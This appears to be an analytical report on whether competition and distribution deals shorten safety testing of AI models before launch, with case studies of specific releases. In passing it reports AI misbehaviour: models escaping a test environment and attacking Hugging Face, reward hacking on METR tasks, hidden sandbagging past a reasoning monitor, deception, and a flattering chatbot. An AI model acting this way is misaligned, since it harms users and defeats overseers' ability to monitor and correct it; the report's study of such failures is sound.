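The US Food and Drug Administration promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In 2008, Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter published a study comparing drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with other drugs. The comparison is useful because the deadline depends on when a company applied, not on how safe its drug is. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter corrected his figures but kept his conclusion. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds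 FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so small errors in the dates could change the comparison. If five of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10 percent and 7 percent. Carpenter replied that the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

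The FDA had said it couldn't reproduce the original numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected figures, only 28 percent of drugs were approved near a deadline. The two sides must have used different dates or different definitions of "near".

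The drugs approved near a deadline may also have been riskier from the start, since reviewers can approve a clearly safe drug early and spend the full period on one that worries them. But if worrying drugs simply take longer, those approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems, and the original study found that they had fewer.

The study tests whether time pressure leads to harm, but not whether competition leads to time pressure, because the deadline came from an agreement about the regulator's work rather than from a rival drug. The deadline also applied after companies had run the trials in their applications, so it limited how long reviewers had to judge the evidence, much as a developer might leave its safety team too little time to read the test results.

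Haste can damage the trials too. In AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial, some participants accidentally received half a dose. Hill and Stein write that extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake, and that correcting it would have meant recruiting new participants.

### Which lessons apply to assistants?

Assistants are easier to update than most older software. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware attack struck more than 200,000 computers without the patch, as August, Dao and Kim describe. Many assistants run mainly on their developers' servers, so a developer can protect every user with one change. That gives it even more reason to launch first and fix problems later. A company that runs software for its customers also bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves, but the model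 in *Patching the Cloud* suggests that this extra cost doesn't necessarily make the company more careful.

Some faults are also much easier to fix than others. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed out a survey of half as many, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But a scientist who wants to improve on a structure from a poor crystal has to start almost from scratch. Similarly, a developer can add restaurant booking to an assistant after launch, but if the underlying model has learned to mislead users, the developer may have to retrain it and repeat the tests. Some harm can't be undone by an update at all, such as when the assistant has already sent a private email to the wrong person.

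Default placement also weakens the case for releasing a product early and fixing it later. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, early release is profitable partly because the market is larger by the time the company patches the product. A start-up's assistant may grow this way, but a default assistant can have millions of users on its first day, before its developer has learned from any failures, unless the company releases it in stages.

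Scientists did worse work on protein structures when they expected rivals, even though the structures come with public quality scores. AI companies may be even more tempted to cut tests that customers never see, because customers can't easily judge an assistant's safety before using it. Competition is more likely to improve safety once a fault becomes public and people can compare how companies respond, as they can with security patches.

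Competition is a less effective safeguard when a product harms people other than its users. An assistant that helps someone commit fraud or attack a computer network can hurt people who have never used it and so can't punish the company by switching to a rival.

Structural genomics groups and channel owners both have little to lose if a rival finishes first, but for different reasons. The groups care little about winning the race, while a channel owner wants the users but already has a way to reach them. Losing can also be more permanent in science, where a scientist can't regain credit for a discovery that someone else has published. An assistant company can compete for a default again when the contract expires, so it should feel less pressure to win any one contract, unless it expects the users it loses to stay with the rival.

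## Has safety testing of AI models become shorter?

Testing has probably become shorter for some testers, but nobody has published enough dates to measure the trend. Most of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters in April 2025 and July 2026. The published accounts attribute the shorter testing to rival developers and customer demand, and don't mention default placement. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Some testing can now start much earlier, but the companies still decide when to launch.

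### What testers told reporters

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers days to evaluate its new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers got less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

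TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that some concerns with GPT-4 surfaced only after two months of testing, so a week of the same tests would have missed them.

OpenAI had also committed to testing whether models fine-tuned (trained further) on specialised data could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A missing test is better evidence of less thorough work than a short testing period, which faster software could explain.

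OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. In The Decoder's summary of the reply, OpenAI defended short tests more than it denied that they had become shorter.

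The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 is a single model, and the six months may be the length of OpenAI's whole testing programme, while the days are how long particular testers had with later models. Short testing windows also weren't new in April 2025. According to miclchen's list, METR received o1-preview only nine days before its launch in September 2024.

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a limit on its use stopped them from running large tests in the time they had. A group with a week of access could therefore spend much of it waiting.

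Together, the two reports don't show a steady decline in testing time. If every tester already had only a few days by April 2025, testing time could not then have fallen from weeks to days by July 2026. The testers in the later report may have worked with other companies, or OpenAI may have given testers more time in between. Axios didn't name the companies.

Evaluators' own reports don't always include how long they had to test a model. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the versions and documents it received but not how many days it had them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does give dates, February 16 to March 16, 2026, but for a different exercise. That exercise covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, so its four weeks weren't a testing window before a launch.

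Some developers have recently slowed down. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Even if testing periods did shrink between 2023 and mid-2026, they may since have grown.

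### How to measure a testing window

The start of a testing window is hard to define because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had given outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards. If testers get an early checkpoint ten weeks before launch and the near-final version one week before, they have ten weeks to learn about the model but only one to check a version close to the one people will use.

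The value of testing an early checkpoint depends on what changes in the model before release. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then kept developing. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A measurement of testing time therefore needs to include the dates of the tested checkpoint and the final model, and the changes made between them.

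Automation makes the number of days a poor measure of how much testing gets done. Suppose a team once ran 1,000 tests a day for 180 days, and better software now lets it run 20,000 a day. It can finish the same 180,000 tests in nine days. But if it takes six days to find a fault, repair it and test the repair, the team could complete 30 rounds of repairs in 180 days but only one in nine days.

Some faults also take time to appear. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on tasks for a long time. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

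A change in the mix of releases can shorten the average testing window without shortening any particular one. If a developer tests one major model for 60 days, and the next year tests another for 60 days and five small updates for 10 days each, its average falls from 60 days to about 18. Testing per model can also fall while the window stays the same. If a team has to test three models in the same three weeks, each model has a three-week window but gets only about a week of the team's time.

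Models have also become harder to test, so a testing period that was once long enough may now be too short. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks by exploiting faults in the tests. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust. With more time, METR might have built better tasks, but running the same tasks for longer would not have settled how to count the cheating.

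Testers' accounts are also selective. People who had enough time have little reason to contact a reporter, which makes short windows look more common than they are. But outside testers depend on the companies for access, so some who were unhappy may have kept quiet. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

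To settle the trend, developers would need to publish the following for each major model:

- when inside and outside testers received their first checkpoint and the final version;
- when the testers delivered their results, when the company decided to launch and when it launched;
- the original launch date and any later changes to it;
- which tests the company planned, ran and dropped, and how many people and how much computing power it used.

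Researchers could then compare major models with each other, and do the same for small updates. Records of changed launch dates and dropped tests would also help show whether a short testing period came from haste or from a plan to do less testing.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would create some of these records automatically. A developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint inside the company for anything other than safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The fingerprint would show which version the developer had finished and when, so the company couldn't later swap in a different one.

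METR has already published a chart showing when most Anthropic employees could first use each internal model. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on an index of AI capability between late February and late September 2026. The delay between internal use and release isn't the same as testing time, though, since a company may hold a model back because of high running costs or to keep it secret.

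### Rivals, investors and China

Accounts of the Financial Times report agree that OpenAI was hurrying because of competition, but name different competitors. The Decoder lists Meta, Google and xAI, while TechBriefly mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Windows Central, one tester attributed the hurry to growing demand for the models.

DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation. It became a prominent competitor in early 2025, several months after METR got its nine days with o1-preview.

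In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress as AI systems take over more of the research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of signatures soon passed 1,200.

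The statement is useful evidence about competitive pressure because it comes from people who help decide how fast their companies move. It is weaker evidence about testing because it concerns the pace of AI research and doesn't mention testing windows. The signatories also had some reason to stress the pressure, since it gives their companies an excuse for not trying to slow down alone. OpenAI delayed Astra on its own a few weeks later, which suggests that a company can resist the pressure, at least when it finds a serious enough risk.

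Journalists covering the statement added investors and China to the list of pressures. About 40 percent of the US stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and American companies fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public when OpenAI delayed Astra. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressures would help determine how long such delays last.

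These accounts support the claim that competition shortens testing. None of them mentions defaults, bundling or distribution deals, so they don't support the narrower claim that competition for placement shortens it.

Testers' silence on placement is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter. They usually know when a model has to be ready but may not know why, and companies keep most distribution contracts secret. Google and Meta also own some of the largest channels to users. If OpenAI hurried because of Google, it may have feared a better Gemini model, a Gemini button on every Android phone, or both.

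A better test would compare models from the same company. If default placement makes companies rush, safety testing should be shorter for models headed for a new phone or operating system than for similar models the company sells only to programmers. Testing should also get shorter when delays push a model's launch closer to a device's shipping date. Without a record of planned and actual dates, outsiders can't check either prediction.

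### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More testing time before the public launch could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

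Release still matters a great deal for assistants, because one that sends private messages to the wrong people does most of its damage after millions of people have it. Testing before internal use and testing before release protect different people, and a company can lengthen one while shortening the other.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with some of the access that employees have. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose evaluators would be able to watch models during training and speak to staff (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

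OpenAI followed in November with four groups, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is placing six people there for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

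A short testing window before launch could be less harmful if evaluators worked inside the company. An evaluator who has watched a model train can design tests for it before the near-final version arrives. A team inside Anthropic might have had experiments ready for Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo didn't formally assess before launch.

But the access is narrower than an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of OpenAI's four groups seem able to talk to its staff, and that none can read its internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. An evaluator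 who can't talk freely to staff may never hear that a manager refused a request for more testing time.

Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose the removals. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, which can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

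The evaluators can delay a launch only indirectly, by finding something that the company decides to fix or by making it embarrassing to go ahead. Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight.

OpenAI can delay the publication of outside evaluators' reports. Its principles for these evaluators include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This protects users if attackers could exploit a problem, but the public might learn about it only after the launch.

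### Government access before release

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for outside evaluation. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company could take part and give the government much less time.

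The framework can delay a launch if a company finishes a model and then waits for the government to examine it. If the company continues its own tests during those 30 days, the government's access may add no time. The framework doesn't guarantee access for independent evaluators.

A company would lose less by delaying a launch if its rivals delayed too. A company that holds back an assistant for 30 days on its own may lose a placement, but if every competitor also waits 30 days, the order of launch need not change. A voluntary framework provides only part of this protection, because competitors can decline to take part and it may not cover foreign developers.

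The order created no licensing requirement, but the government has other ways to stop a release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore delay a launch or interrupt access to a released model, whatever the company has agreed to under the framework.

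In August, Axios reported that the government had not published the details of its review process. The government was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many days government testers have had with any model, or whether companies have shortened other tests to make time for the government's.

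## Which assistant launches were brought forward, and which were held back?

The best-documented rushed launch is OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI scheduled it for the day before a Google conference, and safety staff who asked for more time didn't get it. Competition may also have hurried Microsoft's Bing chat, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. No published account ties any of these dates to a particular button, default or distribution contract. Microsoft and Apple, which own large distribution channels, each held back a feature after announcing it, Microsoft because of an outcry over security and Apple because the product didn't work well enough.

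A rush to launch counts as shown here if people with direct knowledge say the launch was rushed because of competition. It counts as plausible if some of that evidence is missing, and as not shown if the timing is almost the only evidence.

### Bing chat and Bard

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led Google's managers to declare a "code red" the next month. Fortune (2025) wrote that Google's teams probably spent that holiday season racing to respond. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft announced one inside its search engine, Bing, a day later. Neither company has published its earlier schedule, so it isn't clear whether either one moved its announcement date.

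Microsoft owned Windows and the Edge browser but had only a small share of search. It told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. It also let people on the chatbot's waiting list move up by making Microsoft's products the defaults on their PCs.

Bing chat ran on an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft released it to the public five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The two companies had a joint committee to review the safety of such releases. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his board in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In 2024, a former OpenAI researcher told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested the model on Bing users in India without waiting for the committee. Microsoft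 first denied this, then confirmed it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to go more slowly because the chatbot's odd and inaccurate answers would take time to reduce. That comes close to a request for more time that Microsoft refused. But OpenAI was preparing to launch its own product with the same model, so it had a commercial reason to want Microsoft to wait.

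Within days of the launch, users reported that Bing chat insulted and threatened them. It told one journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns in response, and said it hadn't fully expected people to chat for so long. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing on the public, telling Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). The waiting list did limit how many people encountered these faults at first.

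Google had a much larger search business to protect. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Only selected testers could use Bard at that point. Google opened it to people in the United States and Britain on March 21.

Before Google launched Bard, reviewers on its responsible innovation team wrote that the assistant wasn't ready because it could cause harm, Bloomberg reported in April 2023. Their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate.

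Competition, partly over default placement, plausibly rushed both launches. Microsoft wanted searches that Google's defaults had kept from it. Google feared losing those defaults, and soon had a concrete reason to. In March 2023, according to the New York Times, Google employees learned that Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones. But Google had announced Bard a month earlier, so this news can't explain the announcement.

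### GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, which could work with speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference began. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* that the timing was deliberate. Their sources said OpenAI knew Google planned to show new AI features and a similar model at the conference, and wanted to draw attention away from them.

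One source told Kahn and colleagues that safety teams had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. The source said the teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date couldn't change. The teams hadn't finished or verified all the tests by the launch, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

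A Washington Post article, reproduced by the Sun Journal, gives a similar account based on three sources of its own. It describes tests squeezed into a single week, though this may mean only the tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI had introduced its procedure for these tests only months earlier, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun.

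The Post also interviewed a member of the team that ran the tests, who defended them and said a week was enough to complete them. He admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and told the newspaper, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" In April, he and OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results.

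These preparations were a sensible way to cope with a fixed deadline. The fallback version was particularly useful because it let OpenAI keep the date without having to release the version it had just tested. But the fallback couldn't help if the team missed a fault or the reviewers had too little time to recognise one.

Outside testing began much earlier. OpenAI gave red-teamers access to successive versions from early March until late June, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*, so some of that work came after the launch. OpenAI also held back some audio and video features at first to continue safety work on them. The haste mainly affected the text model and the final checks.

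Those checks led to a dispute about persuasion, meaning how well the model could change people's minds. OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model with a "high" score for any risk they covered. In a summary of its results, OpenAI described GPT-4o's persuasion score as borderline medium. One source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher said to coworkers that the true score might be high. OpenAI answered that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests. It also said that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely, but that is weak evidence about persuasion because people who have been manipulated may not know it.

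OpenAI said that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. A spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. Why OpenAI chose May 13 therefore remains in dispute. Kahn and colleagues had several sources for parts of the timeline, and the date supports their account. The report of the refused request appears to rest on one source, but the tester's account of a squeezed schedule makes it easier to believe.

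The accounts therefore show that the launch was rushed, but not that placement played a role. They describe a contest for attention and a reputation for technical leadership. OpenAI was also negotiating with Apple that spring, and Apple announced in June that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. An impressive launch may have helped OpenAI's case, but none of the sources gives that as a reason for the date, and the deal would presumably have survived a two-week delay.

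Four months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. A source told Kahn and colleagues that many of Murati's teams thought it wasn't ready and some staff considered it unsafe, but that Altman overruled them. The team that normally refines a model before release was still working on o1 afterwards. Altman reportedly wanted the release mainly to show investors in a funding round that OpenAI was ahead. Two members of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. OpenAI plausibly rushed the release because of competition, but it was competing for investment.

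### The flattering update of April 2025

A later version of GPT-4o failed more visibly. OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, when one user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot's reply praised them for speaking their truth.

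OpenAI had trained the model partly on which of two answers users preferred. Some employees had warned that relying too heavily on these preferences could make a model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). The method increased daily use of ChatGPT, in what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

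In its May 2025 review, OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the updated model slightly off. Its other tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the update. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Running the same test for longer could have made matters worse, because more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery would have given OpenAI more confidence in the update. The company needed a different test, or managers who gave more weight to the experts' unease. Georgetown Law also points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff over the previous year, which could explain why nobody had built such a test.

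There is no evidence that a rival's launch or a contest for placement set the date. Competition could still have contributed by making OpenAI value user approval too highly. Its staff closely watched daily use and LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

By late 2025, families were suing OpenAI over suicides and delusions they blamed on GPT-4o. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such illness. Even if the families are right, the short testing window in May 2024 may not have caused the harm, because those tests covered help with weapons and attacks, not the effects of months of flattering conversation on a vulnerable person.

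### AI Overviews

Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers placed above its ordinary search results, to all US users in the week of May 14, 2024. People soon found overviews that advised putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. The feature was on by default, and users had no setting to turn it off.

Google had offered an experimental version to volunteers for about a year and had tried it on a small share of ordinary searches that spring. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote on May 30 that the company had also red-teamed the feature extensively, but that nothing was quite like having millions of people use it. She listed more than a dozen changes, including limits on answers drawn from jokes and forum posts.

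No evidence has emerged that Google rushed AI Overviews, such as an earlier schedule, a shortened test or a refused request for more time. Google did have reasons to hurry, because Microsoft and several start-ups already offered AI answers, and reports before the conference suggested that OpenAI would soon announce a search product. But Google already controlled the position on the page, so it wasn't competing for that.

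The case is better evidence about reach. Volunteers in an experiment may ask different questions from the general public, and a fault that affects one search in a million will appear thousands of times a day on a service that handles billions of searches daily. Google controlled the page, so it would have lost little by widening access over several months.

### GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on the LM Arena leaderboard. On December 1, Altman declared a code red. He told staff in a memo to postpone advertising, pause side projects such as the video generator Sora, and concentrate on ChatGPT. He also announced a new reasoning model for the following week, according to Fortune. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, within the week Altman had named and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

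The claim that OpenAI rushed the model comes from two reports. On December 5, The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that competition had led OpenAI to move the release from later in December to about December 9. If so, the launch moved by at most about three weeks.

The report that staff wanted more time comes from a Wall Street Journal article, which Low reproduces, published just before the launch. In one sentence, citing people familiar with the matter, the Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who had asked for a delay to improve the model. The article doesn't mention safety testing, so retellings that describe overruled safety testers go beyond the source. It also doesn't specify how many employees asked for a delay or how long a delay they wanted.

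Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch of GPT-5.2 was rushed. She told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had worked on the model for many months and develops several models at a time. She also told Axios that it was safer than its predecessors on nearly every measure (*OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*).

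The evidence supports much of this account. Nobody could have built the model in the ten days after the memo. OpenAI said that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. One outside user, Matt Shumer, reported having had it since November 25, six days before the code red and 16 days before the launch, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, also told Bloomberg that the company had declared other code reds when it wanted staff to focus on one thing (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

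But a company can work on a model for months and still bring its release forward by two weeks. Shumer's access began a week after Gemini 3 came out, so the timing of his access doesn't rule out a response to Gemini. Customers who try a model for coding or legal work aren't testing its safety. In the accounts by Kahn and Axios, Simo didn't address whether employees had asked for more time.

OpenAI published many test results on the day of the launch. Apollo Research had examined the model for deception and sabotage, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic before release, the more powerful version was deceptive 1.6 percent of the time, less often than GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The faster version had become somewhat easier to trick into breaking its rules, and OpenAI said it would investigate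 this for later updates. The company gave no dates for the tests, so the testing window is unknown.

In April 2026, OpenAI added another result, on how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. Misbehaviour was somewhat harder to detect in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5, and in some cases GPT-5.2 deliberately underperformed without revealing it in its reasoning. This would have been useful to know before launch, but researchers published the tests only in December 2025, so the result's absence from the original results doesn't show that OpenAI skipped a planned check.

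The clearest failure after the launch was GPT-5.2's writing, which Altman admitted OpenAI had "screwed up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. This is consistent with the report that some employees wanted time to improve the model, although Altman blamed a decision to prioritize coding and reasoning.

OpenAI also postponed its adults-only features at the same time, so the code red didn't bring every launch forward. It had promised them for December 2025 but moved them to the next quarter because it couldn't yet reliably tell teenagers from adults.

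OpenAI plausibly rushed GPT-5.2, but the evidence does not show that default placement was a reason. Altman told journalists that week he expected OpenAI to compete mainly with Apple, because devices would shape how people use AI. Bloomberg had reported in November that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year to use Gemini in Siri. OpenAI therefore had reason to worry about losing access to iPhone users, but the reports on the code red discuss a leaderboard, business customers and ChatGPT's growth.

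### Launches in 2026

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

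Of these cases, this one links a release schedule most directly to documented harm. The reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than someone's memory of a meeting. However, the employees asked for safer tests rather than longer ones, and it isn't certain that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. The article also doesn't explain why the models had to be on time. Pressure from rivals is a plausible reason, and nothing in the article suggests that default placement was involved.

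The other well-documented decisions of 2026 are delays. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had security concerns, weeks after it had delayed an earlier Astra model. The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and after the attack on Hugging Face had made another failure much more damaging.

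Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners in April because of its hacking capabilities. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that the government had requested this and would approve customers one by one, The Information reported. He also called the limited release the best way to reach a general one as soon as possible. OpenAI still wanted to launch quickly, but the government influenced the date more than any rival did.

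### Recall

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes frequent screenshots on a PC and uses AI to let the owner search them. It was due to launch on June 18 with Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer from Microsoft and other manufacturers.

Security researchers who obtained an early version of Recall found that it kept its records in a database that other software on the PC could read. An attacker who got into the computer could have copied months of someone's activity. On June 7, Microsoft said it would add encryption and leave Recall off unless the owner turned it on. On June 13, it withdrew the feature from the launch. Volunteers in its Windows testing programme got Recall that November, and other owners of suitable PCs got it in April 2025.

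Microsoft had kept Recall out of that testing programme until then. The original plan therefore looks hastier than most of the launches described here. Microsoft had a reason to hurry, because Recall was meant to help sell the new PCs, but it is not known whether the company had shortened any tests to meet the launch date.

Fear for its reputation best explains why Microsoft postponed Recall. In April, a US government review board blamed the company's weak security for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. In May, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Brad Smith, the company's president, testified to Congress about the intrusion on the same day that Microsoft announced the postponement.

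Microsoft lost little by delaying Recall because it controls Windows. The computers went on sale on June 18 without Recall, and Microsoft added it later through an update. No other company could take Recall's place in the meantime. Suppliers without their own operating system can rarely delay like this, because a phone maker that needs an assistant by a certain date can choose another supplier's.

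### Siri

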